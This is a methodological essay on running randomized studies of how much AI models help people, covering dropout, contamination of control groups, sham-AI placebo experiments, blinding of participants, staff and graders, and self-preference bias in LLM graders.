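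The same difficulty arises inside AI companies. In November 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's research, which drew on benchmark results, interviews and informal staff polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with the most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called the polls very weak evidence. Researchers cannot directly check such a claim without people who work under a no-AI condition.

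### Leaving an online study after learning the condition

Participants in an online study can leave by closing a browser tab, and reading "You will work without AI" gives some of them a reason to do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each condition has 100 people. In each condition, 50 people are more able and pass the task 60% of the time, while the other 50 pass 20% of the time. The AI model helps nobody, so both conditions should have a pass rate of 40%. After reading the message, 20 of the less able control participants leave.

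The 80 people who stay in the control group pass at 45%, so a model with no effect appears to lower the pass rate by five percentage points. If the team counts the 20 who leave as failures, the control group passes at 36% and the model appears to raise the rate by four points. A careful team can report both figures, but both are wrong because the true effect is zero.

A study team should try to learn how participants who drop out would have done on the final test, for example by offering full payment to anyone who takes it, even if they skipped the earlier work. The team should also compare the baseline scores of the dropouts in each arm, since the arms can lose different kinds of participants even when their dropout rates are equal.

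A run-in session without AI before randomization may prevent much of the later dropout. People unwilling to work without a chatbot then leave before they are assigned to a group, so their departure narrows the population studied instead of biasing the comparison.

### Using AI in secret

Control participants who stay in the study may still use AI. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and the AI summaries that search engines add to their results. Control participants could read discussion forums but not post questions, and the team blocked email and messaging so nobody could ask for outside help. The rules also forbade all participants from studying for the tasks at home.

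Even so, four of the 76 control participants said in the exit survey that they had occasionally used AI, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Excluding them did not change the trial's conclusions. The true number may be higher, because participants had to admit to breaking a rule.

Reviewers of screen recordings from METR's early-2025 study found AI use in three of 54 no-AI tasks, at least one of them apparently by accident. Recordings do not depend on participants reporting their AI use honestly, but they would miss a chatbot used on a phone. METR also let developers use search engines in the no-AI condition, although some search engines use AI in the background. A team should decide beforehand whether AI summaries in search results count as AI, and tell participants.

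How far contamination shrinks the difference between the conditions depends on how many control participants use AI. Suppose that 40% of people pass without AI and 60% pass with it. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses AI to full effect, the control group passes at 44%, and the apparent benefit falls from 20 percentage points to 16. A team that knows how many people used AI can estimate the original effect:

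effect of using AI = difference between the groups ÷ (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the control group)

Here the formula gives 16 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 20 points. It assumes that assignment affects results only through AI use, so it fails if control participants also try less hard because they are disappointed with their assignment. It also requires an accurate count of who used AI.

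The contamination these two studies detected would hardly change their results. If the four Active Site participants had used AI as much as the AI group did, the study would have underestimated AI's effect by only about a twentieth. In METR's early-2025 study, AI apparently slowed people down. Secret use would have made that slowdown look smaller, so it cannot explain the result.

### Remedies

Giving everyone the same task prevents participants from holding tasks back, but the result then depends on the task the investigators choose. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), all the programmers built a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, with or without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Those with Copilot were 56% faster. Becker and colleagues object that most programming is unlike this task, and that the model's training data probably included many similar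 programs.

As a compromise, investigators can take tasks from the developer's real backlog by a rule, such as every task due in the next month. They would also need access to private task lists, since about half of the tasks in METR's early-2025 study did not formally appear in the projects' public records. If developers may still exclude tasks, they should at least record each exclusion and forecast how long the task would take with and without AI. The investigators can then report what share of the work was excluded and how much developers expected AI to help with it.

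Assigning each developer to a single condition also removes the incentive to hold back particular tasks. But METR expects this to make recruitment harder, because a participant might have to do every task without AI. It would also make the estimate less precise, because differences in skill between developers would no longer cancel out.

A less drastic change is to make the no-AI condition rarer. If only one task in five goes to that condition, a developer risks much less by entering each task. The loss of precision is modest, since 800 tasks split this way give about the same precision as 512 split evenly. This would probably bring in some reluctant developers, but perhaps not one who might have to do 20 hours of work by hand.

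Having participants promise before assignment to finish every task costs nothing and seems to have worked fairly well in early 2025. It probably works less well when participants find the no-AI condition painful. Hong and colleagues added a financial incentive, paying participants by the hour with a bonus for completing the protocol.

Higher pay should also persuade more people to join. This may be expensive, since the median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because its estimates of respondents' salaries were uncertain and partly because the value of an employee's AI use goes to the employer. METR suggests that future surveys take AI away from some respondents for a month. Trials may also get more expensive as AI improves, because working without it will take relatively more effort.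 A team could test whether pay affects the result by randomly offering some recruits $50 an hour and others $150. If AI helps the better-paid group more, a study paying only $50 would probably miss the people who benefit most.

Promising control participants access to the AI model after the study may make them more willing to wait when the model is new or expensive. This promise would have done little for METR's developers, who could already use AI on all their other work. After the last session, a team can also offer an amnesty, a promise that admitting to AI use will not affect anyone's pay. Announcing the amnesty earlier could encourage people to break the rule. It should give a more accurate count of AI use for the formula above, though it doesn't prevent contamination.

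Investigators should not move people who make such admissions to the AI group or drop them from the main analysis, because people who break the rules may be more resourceful than other participants or may be struggling more. Intention-to-treat analysis rules out both changes, so it measures the effect of being offered AI, including on people in the AI group who ignore it.

In the Active Site trial's cell culture task, the choice of analysis determined whether the result was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. With everyone kept in their assigned group, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded (p = 0.059). Among the 64 people in each group who had met the attendance rule, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Only four of the 25 people excluded from the second analysis had succeeded, two from each group, so excluding them raised both success rates.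 It also widened the gap from about 14 percentage points to 17.

Unfinished tasks have no completion time to include in a study that measures time. The team can set a limit in advance, such as eight hours, and compare the share of all assigned tasks that developers finish within it. This keeps abandoned tasks in the analysis, but no analysis can recover tasks that developers never entered into the study.

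## Participants who know their condition, and control tools that can hide it

Even participants who finish every task and never secretly open a chatbot may perform differently because they know which tool they have. Experiments with sham AI show that people's beliefs about a tool usually change what they expect from it, but they have not yet shown convincingly that these beliefs affect performance. Researchers can hide some information from participants, and the best way to do so depends on the question the study has to answer.

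### Experiments in which nobody had AI

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, ran two online experiments in which no participant got help from AI. Participants had 45 seconds to rearrange some letters into an English word. In the first experiment, they all read about three versions of the puzzle program and then were told which one they had. One version supposedly used AI to make the puzzles easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. Another supposedly used AI to judge participants' stress through the webcam and adjust the difficulty accordingly. The third did not adapt. In reality, all participants got the same 20 words in random order. Kosch and colleagues analysed data from 255 of the 369 participants. The largest group they excluded was 75 people who had misunderstood the descriptions.

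In the second experiment, 100 people each solved 40 puzzles with the sham webcam AI supposedly on and 40 without it, and half of them started with the sham AI. Kosch and colleagues analysed data from 75 of the participants.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tested whether a negative description would make a sham AI harmful. In a laboratory, they flashed a letter on a screen for a twentieth of a second and asked 66 participants which of two letters it had been. Each person did this 200 times while an AI supposedly adjusted the pace to their stress, which electrodes measured, and 200 times with the AI supposedly off. The pace was random throughout. About half of the participants had read that the AI was reliable and improved performance, and the rest that it was unreliable, worsened performance and increased stress.

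The table compares the sham AI with no AI in each experiment. Kloft and colleagues' figures for expected performance are averages of participants' estimates from before and after the task.

| Experiment | People analysed | Expected performance, sham AI and no AI | Measured performance, sham AI and no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, AI that reacts to mistakes | 177 | Higher with sham AI (p = 0.001) | 71.1% and 70.6% of puzzles solved |
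| Kosch and colleagues, webcam AI, separate groups | 162 | No clear difference (p = 0.086) | 67.6% and 70.6% of puzzles solved |
| Kosch and colleagues, webcam AI, same people | 75 | 24.4 and 21.1 puzzles out of 40 | 61.2% and 60.8% of puzzles solved |
| Kloft and colleagues, AI that sets the pace | 64 for expectations, 58 for performance | 142 and 130 answers out of 200 | 90.1% and 89.4% correct, in 604 and 611 milliseconds |

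### Expectations changed more than performance

In the second puzzle experiment, people expected to solve about three more puzzles with the sham AI, but they solved about 24 out of 40 either way. Even after finishing, they rated their performance higher with the sham AI. A study that relied on participants' ratings would therefore have found a benefit from a tool that did nothing.

These experiments could still have missed a moderate effect on scores. Kosch and colleagues planned the second experiment assuming that the difference between a person's two scores would have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, but their results imply about 25. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly five points worse with the sham AI to six points better, which includes an effect that would matter in an uplift study.

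Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected more from the sham AI gained more from it (r = 0.28). They consider this partial evidence that belief affects performance. But participants made their second forecast after finishing the first set of puzzles. Someone who noticed they were improving could have forecast a higher score and then achieved it, whatever they believed about the AI.

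Kloft and colleagues reported better performance with the sham AI, and describing the AI negatively made no difference. Participants were only seven milliseconds faster with the sham AI, whereas practice alone made them 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session. The statistical model used more than 22,000 separate responses and assumed that the sham AI affected everyone equally, which makes the result look more certain than 58 people can justify. Kloft and colleagues give a standardised effect of 0.12 for the raw reaction times. With 58 people, a simple comparison of each person's two average times could not distinguish an effect of that size from chance.

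Participants' own reports give another reason to doubt that belief caused the gain. After learning the truth, 27 of the 64 said that they had fully believed in the AI, 27 that they had been partly suspicious, and 10 that they had not believed in it. The gain was similar in all three groups, although a gain caused by belief should have been smaller among the sceptics. This evidence is weak, because only ten people said they had not believed, and some may have claimed in hindsight to have seen through the story.

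The finding about expectations is stronger. Kloft and colleagues repeated that part online and analysed 90 people, all of whom read the negative description. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no difference, people rated their expected performance with the AI at 5.1. Those who had to answer questions about the description correctly before continuing rated it at 4.6, and no longer expected to give more correct answers with the AI. Warning participants that a model is unreliable can therefore lower their expectations, but probably will not make them neutral.

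### Newer experiments and an eight-week trial

*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a computer mouse. Participants expected to do better when they thought AI supported the mouse, even though a mouse is a very familiar device. Neither their measured performance nor their later ratings improved. According to the article, earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether such expectations affect performance.

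In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), participants used a real LLM, but some read a description that did not match it. The article concludes that people's evaluations of LLMs reflect their expectations more than the model's performance. This setting is closer to an uplift study than word puzzles are, but the conclusion is about ratings and does not show that a flattering description improves people's work.

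All of these findings come from short tasks that left participants little choice about how to work. Someone with 45 seconds per puzzle has little chance to persist longer because they believe in an AI. In a study that lasts for weeks, participants decide when to start, what to attempt and when to give up, so belief has far more opportunity to affect the result.

Participants' beliefs changed over such a period in the Active Site trial, where Hong and colleagues surveyed them in the second and eighth weeks. Between the surveys, participants with LLMs became less convinced that the models helped them, while those without became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so Hong and colleagues attribute the change to the models' limitations rather than the difficulty of the work. The comparison is imperfect because participants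 without LLMs had to imagine how much the models would have helped.

If enthusiasm raised the LLM group's performance at first, the effect may have faded as the models disappointed them. The control group's growing belief could have lowered its performance by making members feel they were working at an unfair disadvantage. The surveys cannot show whether either happened. But belief could easily have influenced one of the trial's more positive findings. More LLM participants started tasks, and the LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Either useful answers from the models or greater confidence to begin could explain this.

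### What each control tool hides

The table below lists the main options for a control condition. Teams can combine some of them, for example by giving the control group a search engine and leaving the hypothesis out of the consent form.

| Control | What it hides | What participants still know | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same screen with AI switched off | Differences in layout and other features | That they have no AI | What do the AI functions add to this software? |
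| Search engine | Almost nothing | That they have no chatbot | What does the model add to tools people already use? |
| Older or weaker model in an identical window | Which model they have | That they have AI | What does the new model add to the older one? |
| Sham AI | That the AI gives no help | Nothing, if they believe the story | Does the AI help more than belief in it does? |
| Hypothesis left out of the consent form | What the researchers expect to find | Which tool they have | The same question as the control tool, with less pressure to confirm the hypothesis |

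*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving both groups the same layout and disabling the AI features for the control group. This does not blind anyone, but it keeps the AI group from doing better merely because its text editor is easier to use. A greyed-out chat box would constantly remind control participants of what they lack, so it is better to fill that space with something ordinary, such as a notepad.

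A search engine is a realistic comparison when people would otherwise search the web, but the measured effect also depends on what other tools they have. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before GitHub Copilot, so a study of Copilot measures what it adds to those earlier tools. Other studies give the control group access to human experts or different software, so their results are not comparable with those of a study that allows only web searches.

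Participants may also expect less from this active control than from a chatbot. In 2013, the psychologist Walter Boot and colleagues argued that giving both groups a plausible task rules out a placebo effect in psychological interventions only if both groups expect the same improvement, which researchers have to measure. They used studies of video-game training as their example. The control participants in the Active Site trial had a useful tool but came to believe they were missing a better one.

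**Sham AI.** A sham works best when the supposed AI operates in the background, as it did in the puzzle program. A team could similarly claim that AI is choosing the order of search results. Participants would recognize a sham chatbot if its replies were useless. If its replies are wrong but convincing, the control group may do worse than it would with no tool at all, which makes the real AI look better than it is. Placebo controls are also rare in software research. Kosch and colleagues found 27 relevant publications, only four of which used one.

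**Hypothesis left out of the consent form.** Participants who know that researchers hope to show a benefit from AI may try to provide one. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) used a cover story to avoid this kind of problem. Participants thought they were judging the accuracy of AI-generated text and learned only afterwards that the research was about refusals. An uplift team often does not need a cover story. The consent form can describe several sets of online tools and say that each participant will use one, without saying which the team expects to work best. Participants will still have their own expectations, and results from Kloft and colleagues suggest that careful wording will not remove them.

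### Hiding one model behind another

A study that compares two chatbots comes closest to a placebo-controlled drug trial. All participants use the same chat window, which doesn't show the model's name, and the server sends their messages to either the new model or an older one. Participants know they have AI but not which model, so they should begin with similar expectations.

They may still work it out from differences between the models:

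- **Speed.** A fast model is easy to recognise if participants know that older models are slower, or the reverse. The server can hold back the faster model's answers and display all text at the same pace. This also removes any benefit that comes from speed, so the team should decide beforehand whether speed is part of what it wants to measure.
- **Refusals.** One model may decline a request that the other answers. The team can give both models the same safety settings and replace every refusal with the same neutral sentence. It should count refusals throughout the study, because a company can change a model's behaviour without notice. One of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw what was supposedly the same model begin to refuse far more often.
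- **Style and features.** Models differ in the length and layout of their answers, and many will give their name if asked. The team can instruct both to use plain paragraphs and not to identify themselves. If only one of them accepts images, the team has to switch that feature off or accept that it will reveal the model.
- **Quality.** Good answers may suggest the newer model. The team cannot remove this clue without removing the treatment. It can make comparisons harder by giving each person only one model and keeping participants from discussing their sessions.

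If every participant has the same fixed questions, the team can also generate the answers in advance, as in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. This prevents differences in speed and unexpected changes to the model. But participants then can't ask follow-up questions, which are a large part of how people use chatbots.

Before the study, the team should ask a few outsiders to use one model each and guess which one they had. Any clue they mention other than the quality of the answers is worth fixing.

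The main drawback of comparing two models is that it does not show how much either one improves on working without AI. Adding a group with a search engine solves this. For example, 40% of participants might pass with the search engine, 50% with the older model and 58% with the new one. If participants could not tell the models apart, their expectations would explain little of the eight-point difference between the models. But the 18-point difference between the new model and the search engine could include the effect of participants knowing they had AI.

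### Crossing the tool with the label

A two-by-two design can measure the effects of the tool and of belief separately. The team randomly decides whether each person gets AI and, independently, whether they are told they have it. What they are told is therefore correct for only half of the participants.

Written hints are one way to do this. Beside each task, participants see hints that either an AI model writes in response to their draft or the team copies from a textbook. The screen describes them as coming from an "AI assistant" or a "hint library". In this invented example, the table gives the average score in each group, out of 100:

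| | Told they have no AI | Told they have AI |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 50 | 54 |
| **AI** | 60 | 70 |

The effects are:

- Tool effect when participants think they have no AI: 60 − 50 = 10
- Tool effect when participants think they have AI: 70 − 54 = 16
- Belief effect without AI: 54 − 50 = 4
- Belief effect with AI: 70 − 60 = 10
- Interaction: 16 − 10 = 6

The interaction is the extra effect of both having AI and knowing it. Participants might read the hints more carefully if they think an AI wrote them for their own draft, which helps more when the hints do fit the draft. The interaction could also be negative, because participants who distrust AI might ignore good hints if they know an AI wrote them.

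An ordinary unblinded study compares only people who have AI and know it with people who have no AI and know it. It would report a difference of 70 − 50 = 20 points, which combines all three effects:

20 = 10 (tool) + 4 (belief) + 6 (interaction)

The example also shows that the tool's effect may depend on what participants believe. The tool adds 10 points for people who think they have no AI and 16 for people who think they do. When the interaction is large, a report should give both figures, because the average of 13 applies to neither group.

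The interaction is harder to measure than the average tool effect because its standard error is twice as large. Estimating it equally precisely takes four times as many people, which is also the rule of thumb in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. With that many people and a standard deviation of 20 points in scores, the 95% interval would be about 7.5 points either way for the average tool effect and about 15 for the interaction. A team would need about 1,400 people for an 80% chance of detecting the six-point interaction in the example.

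Most teams would do better to leave out the group that has AI but thinks it does not. With the other three groups, they can still measure what AI adds for people who believe they have it (16 points) and what that belief adds for people without AI (4 points). Dropping the group also avoids the least plausible deception, since nobody chatting with an LLM will believe it is a hint library.

An easier test is to give everyone the same AI model and randomly vary only the description. One description can stress the model's strengths and the other its known errors. If both are true, the team does not have to deceive anyone. Comparing the groups shows whether expectations affect performance on the study's own task. If they make little difference, the lack of blinding is less of a concern, though a description may change expectations much less than taking the AI away would.

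### Measuring expectations

Every uplift team can measure participants' expectations, even if it cannot hide their condition from them. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* recommends this as an alternative to placebo or active controls. The most useful forecasts are in the same units as the result, such as how many of 40 puzzles a person will solve, because the team can compare them with the score. It cannot do this with ratings from "much worse" to "much better".

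Timing determines what the answers mean:

- **Before assignment**, everyone should forecast their score both with the AI and with the control tool. The team can safely use these answers in the analysis, as METR did in its first study.
- **Just after assignment**, a second forecast shows how much learning the condition raised one group's hopes or lowered the other's.
- **During and after a long study**, repeated forecasts show whether the difference persists. The Active Site surveys suggest that it may not.

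If the AI helps mainly the participants who expected it to, their expectations may be part of the reason. But some participants may have expected help because they know when a tool suits them. The programmers in METR's first study badly misjudged the size of AI's effect but had some idea of which tasks it suited.

Adjusting for the forecasts that participants make after assignment, in order to remove the effect of belief, can introduce a new bias. An AI user with low hopes and a control participant with high hopes may give the same forecast, but the AI user is probably a pessimist or a weak performer and the control participant an optimist or a strong one. Matching them on the forecast makes the groups less comparable, so researchers should use these forecasts only to describe what participants believed.

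A team can also test a control tool before the study by showing the descriptions of both tools to people from the same population who will not take part, and asking them to forecast their scores with each. If they expect much higher scores with the AI, the control does not equalise expectations, and the team can choose a different control or report the gap. The questions should have the same wording for both tools, because asking only how much AI will help reveals the hypothesis.

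### What deception costs

Researchers can hide a model's name without deceiving participants, who can agree to use one of two AI models and learn which one after the study. A sham AI or a false label does deceive participants, so they cannot give fully informed consent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* requires approval from an ethics board and a debriefing, in which researchers tell participants the truth afterwards. Kosch et al. and Kloft et al. obtained approval and debriefed participants, then let them decide whether the researchers could use their data.

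Small deceptions are easier to justify. The participants in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* knew from the consent form that they would talk to an LLM and that researchers would analyse the conversations. Only the description of the model was false, and the ethics board judged that this posed no risk of harm.

Telling people they have no AI when they do is more serious. Under the same guidelines, participants should know that AI is involved, that their interactions are logged and that their data are processed. Someone who thinks they are using a hint library may type things they would never willingly send to an AI company. In a laboratory, false advice from a sham chatbot about chemicals or equipment could injure someone, so a sham is unsuitable for such work even if participants would believe it was real.

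Deception also makes later studies harder. More than half of Kloft and colleagues' participants were at least partly suspicious, and people who have been debriefed once will probably be more suspicious the next time. This matters most in small professions such as virology or computer security, where several teams may recruit the same people. Participants may also tell others who have not yet taken part about the deception, so a team that enrols people over several months may have to postpone the debriefing until everyone has finished.

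### Whether to remove the effect of belief

Paskov and colleagues describe a choice between treating expectancy effects as a confound and treating them as part of real AI use. The right choice depends on what the study claims. If it claims to isolate what the model can do, expectancy effects weaken its internal validity, the extent to which the model caused the measured difference. They also weaken comparisons between studies that described AI differently or recruited different kinds of people.

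The case for removing the effects of participants' expectations is strongest when the claim is about a model's capability. Suppose a company reports that its new model helps novices more than the previous one did. If participants in the later study had read months of excited news about AI, the difference could come from the news. The company might then tighten its safeguards or advertise an improvement even if the new model was no more helpful. Expectations also change while the model stays the same, as they did in the Active Site trial, so a result that depends on them may not last.

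Participants' knowledge that they are using a chatbot affects what they ask and how much they trust the answers. A person who thinks a chatbot makes a dangerous project feasible may also begin one that they would never have tried alone. An estimate of the effect of releasing a model should include this effect, and would be too low without it.

An unblinded study does not necessarily reproduce the expectations of real users. Its participants may have volunteered because they like AI, and the researchers may have told them they would use an especially powerful model. If the team wants to keep the effect of belief in the model, it should tell participants roughly what the public will hear. Most studies also give everyone the same tasks and pay them to try. These studies can measure whether belief makes people persist, but not whether it makes more people start a project.

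For a claim about capability, the best practical control is usually an older model in an identical window, with expectations measured in both groups. In the two-by-two example, the relevant figure would be 10 or 16 points, depending on what users believe. For a claim about the effect of release, it is better to compare an openly labelled AI model with whatever people would use without it, and the relevant figure would be the full 20 points. A team that has only an unblinded comparison with a search engine can make the claim about release, within the limits of its participants and tasks, but cannot attribute all 20 points to the quality of the model's answers.

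## Blinding graders, staff and analysts

A team that cannot blind its participants can usually still blind the people who measure, grade and analyse their work. These people don't have to use the chatbot, so the team only has to hide the assignments, and any clues to them. This is fairly easy when an instrument measures the result, but much harder when people grade text or code, because the chatbot's style may show in the work.

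The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested blinding graders and analysts as a partial remedy when participants know their condition. The remedy is partial because disappointed control participants may still do worse work.

### How the Active Site trial separated names from samples

In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues gave each participant a pseudonym, such as "Wise Wolf", to use during sessions and a separate code, such as WZQZ, for labelling samples. They told participants to keep the code secret and use it for nothing else, so a staff member who saw Wise Wolf using a chatbot could not tell which samples were Wise Wolf's. The codes were not sequential, so nobody could infer a participant's place on a list from their code.

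The two coordinators who collected the samples knew the conditions but did no grading or analysis. The team then mixed samples from both conditions and measured them in batches. If staff had measured each sample as it arrived, they might have noticed that several in a row came from the same room.

Blinding was worthwhile even for instrument readings, because people decide whether to repeat a doubtful reading or reject a spoiled sample. For two of the tasks, participants also submitted their own results, which staff then checked.

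An independent committee of three, also blinded, decided which participants had followed the protocol closely enough for the secondary analysis. It used attendance logs and records of when participants completed tasks, which look the same in both conditions. A rule such as "sent the chatbot at least ten messages" would have revealed the conditions to the committee and could have excluded people only from the AI group.

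The separate rooms were the weak point because staff could use them to tell who was in which condition. The blinding therefore depended on 153 people keeping their codes secret for eight weeks.

### Changing a threshold after the study

To pass one of the three tasks in the main outcome, participants had to produce a minimum amount of a substance. After the study, but before unblinding, Hong and colleagues lowered this threshold to a fifth of its original value. They explained that the materials they had supplied limited how much participants could make, and set the new threshold to match what their own staff achieved.

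An invented example shows why the timing matters. Suppose each group has 20 people, 15 of whom produce nothing. The other five produce 2, 3, 4, 4 and 9 units in the AI group, and 1, 1, 6, 11 and 12 in the control group.

| Threshold | AI group passing | Control group passing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 0% | 10% |
| 5 units | 5% | 15% |
| 2 units | 25% | 15% |

Researchers who knew which group each amount came from could choose a threshold that made AI look harmful or helpful, and could probably find a sensible reason for either choice. Blinded researchers, who see the ten amounts in a single list, can tell that a threshold of 10 is too strict but not which group a lower one will favour.

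Hong and colleagues also changed their main statistical test. Their registered test was accurate only with a reasonable number of successes, and successes turned out to be rare. The final analysis plan, which they registered during the study and before unblinding, named an exact test instead. The change did not affect the conclusion, as the exact test gave a p-value of 0.76 and the original would have given about 0.64.

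The team also finished its analysis code before unblinding. Readers still have to trust that the researchers were blinded when they made these changes, because a registration proves only when a team fixed its plan.

Analyses that a team adds later do not have this protection. Because so few people completed the main outcome, Hong and colleagues added a post hoc model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that access to LLMs multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), which is more favourable than the ratio of 0.79 for the main outcome. They chose the model by how well it predicted held-out data, and the alternatives gave broadly similar pooled estimates, which limited their ability to choose a model for its favourable result. But they decided to pool the tasks only after the planned analysis had proved uninformative, which is a reason for more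 caution than the width of the interval alone would justify.

### Staff who help, and studies without graders

Staff can affect a result before anyone grades it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use ChatGPT and the internet, and five could use only the internet. An instrument checked the final product, so there was little risk of biased grading. But experts watched the participants and offered help to anyone who got stuck, for instance with writing another prompt, and an expert giving that help would know the participant's condition.

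Four of the five people with ChatGPT completed the procedure within two attempts, as did three of the five without it. A single well-timed hint from an observer could explain the difference. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the observers' help makes the completion rates an unreliable measure of the task's difficulty, and they recommend clear rules on how observers should interact with participants.

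Active Site's staff avoided the problem by giving no technical instruction. If a study has to offer help, participants can send written questions to someone in another building who can't see their screens and doesn't know their condition. Participants may mention the chatbot in their questions, so a coordinator should remove those mentions before passing the questions on. The team should also log every answer to compare how much help each group received.

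Programming studies have often avoided graders by measuring time, as METR's two developer studies and the 2023 study of GitHub Copilot did. Graders' preferences about style can't affect a time measurement, but time doesn't measure quality. In METR's late-2025 study, the developers also reported their own times and knew the condition. Medical studies can seldom avoid graders this way, because somebody usually has to judge a written diagnosis or piece of advice.

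### How well readers recognise AI-written text

Removing names from a text does not blind a grader who can recognise a chatbot's prose. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, tested whether nine freelancers could recognise such prose. Each round used 30 articles from American newspapers and magazines and 30 that an AI model had written from the same headlines.

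Four of the freelancers did not use LLMs for writing. In the first round, they identified 57% of the AI articles but also labelled about 52% of the human articles as AI. Their accuracy was close to chance, though they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five often used LLMs for writing. They identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled only about 4% of the human ones. Over five rounds, the majority vote of these five was wrong about one of the 300 articles, although they received no training or feedback.

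They relied mostly on words that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial", and on formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. Individuals were less reliable than the vote. One of the five identified only 17% of the articles by a newer model, o1-pro, and none after the model had received instructions to write more like a human.

Recognising AI text biases a comparison only if it changes the score. Suppose a grader adds b points to any work that they believe a chatbot helped to write. If they believe this of a share t of the AI group's work and a share f of the control group's work, the false difference between the groups is:

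bt − bf = b(t − f)

A grader who dislikes chatbots might deduct half a point out of ten (b = −0.5) from work they think came from the AI group. If the grader identifies that work as accurately as the frequent users did, the AI group's average falls by 0.44 points relative to the control group's. If the grader is as accurate as the other four, the difference is only about 0.03 points, because the grader penalises both groups almost equally.

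A team might therefore look for graders who never use chatbots. Qualified experts who don't use them are probably getting harder to find, and they can still give fluent prose higher scores without suspecting that it came from AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this as a threat to validity, since AI may raise scores through "superficial fluency or verbosity" without improving the person's capability.

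AI text could be easier or harder to recognise in an uplift study than in these articles. Participants edit a chatbot's text and mix it with their own, which should disguise it. But professional journalists wrote the human articles, and their writing probably looks more like a chatbot's than a novice's unaided writing does. Russell's team also used models from 2024. A careful team should assume that graders who often use chatbots will recognise much of the unedited AI text, and can check by asking them to guess each author's condition.

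### AI graders and their own model family

Many language models favour text written by themselves or by related models from the same developer, which can bias the grading if a model is the grader. Some teams may still prefer a model because it is cheap and has no career stake in the result.

An AI grader's bias toward its own answers is hard to measure because it may prefer them for being better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing the model's scores with trusted scores for the same answers. Another solution is to compare several AI graders on the same answer.

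Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked the eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. This preference ranged from 0.32 places for one of the Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For all answers from the grader's own model family, including its own, the average preference was 1.27 places.

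Hiding the names did not reduce the preference, which fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, when Ansari and colleagues revealed them for 200 of the questions. Detailed scoring criteria did not help either, since the preference was 1.26 places without them.

Scores and rankings sometimes conflicted. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other models did on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. This can happen when a grader is strict with all answers. In an uplift study, the same grader marks both groups, so general strictness cancels out and rankings are the better guide to the risk that a model favors its own answers.

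*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) looked at family preference alone, because no model in the study graded its own text. The study used four older families of openly available models and 9,312 comparisons between pairs of answers. Graders supported their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other graders did. A cruder method, which compared each grader's support for its own family with its support for the others, made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost neutral, mainly because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. The corrected figure was 7.6 points for both.

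Familiarity may explain much of the preference. Words and word fragments in text from a grader's own family were, on average, about twice as predictable to the grader as those in other text. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for predictability, the family effect shrank by 61%, though they do not claim this proves that familiarity is the cause.

Not every model has this bias. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama graders favoured their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%, but a Qwen grader was 2.8% harsher on its own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own text, while older Claude models hardly did and Llama 3 8B marked its own text down. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested graders that also handle images, reports that every model preferred its own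 output, and that nine of 12 pairings of Qwen-based models showed a family preference. A team therefore has to test the grader it plans to use.

All these studies compared AI text with other AI text, whereas an uplift study compares AI-assisted work with unassisted human work. If all AI graders favour AI prose, this would distort an uplift study but would not show up when the graders are compared with one another. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, which found that AI graders may favour AI-written clinical answers over human ones, partly because of length and style. Some long answers scored well when paired with unrelated questions. In Ansari and colleagues' own data, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. Doctors had not yet finished their blinded review of the answers, so it is unclear how many of the longer answers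 deserved their higher ranks.

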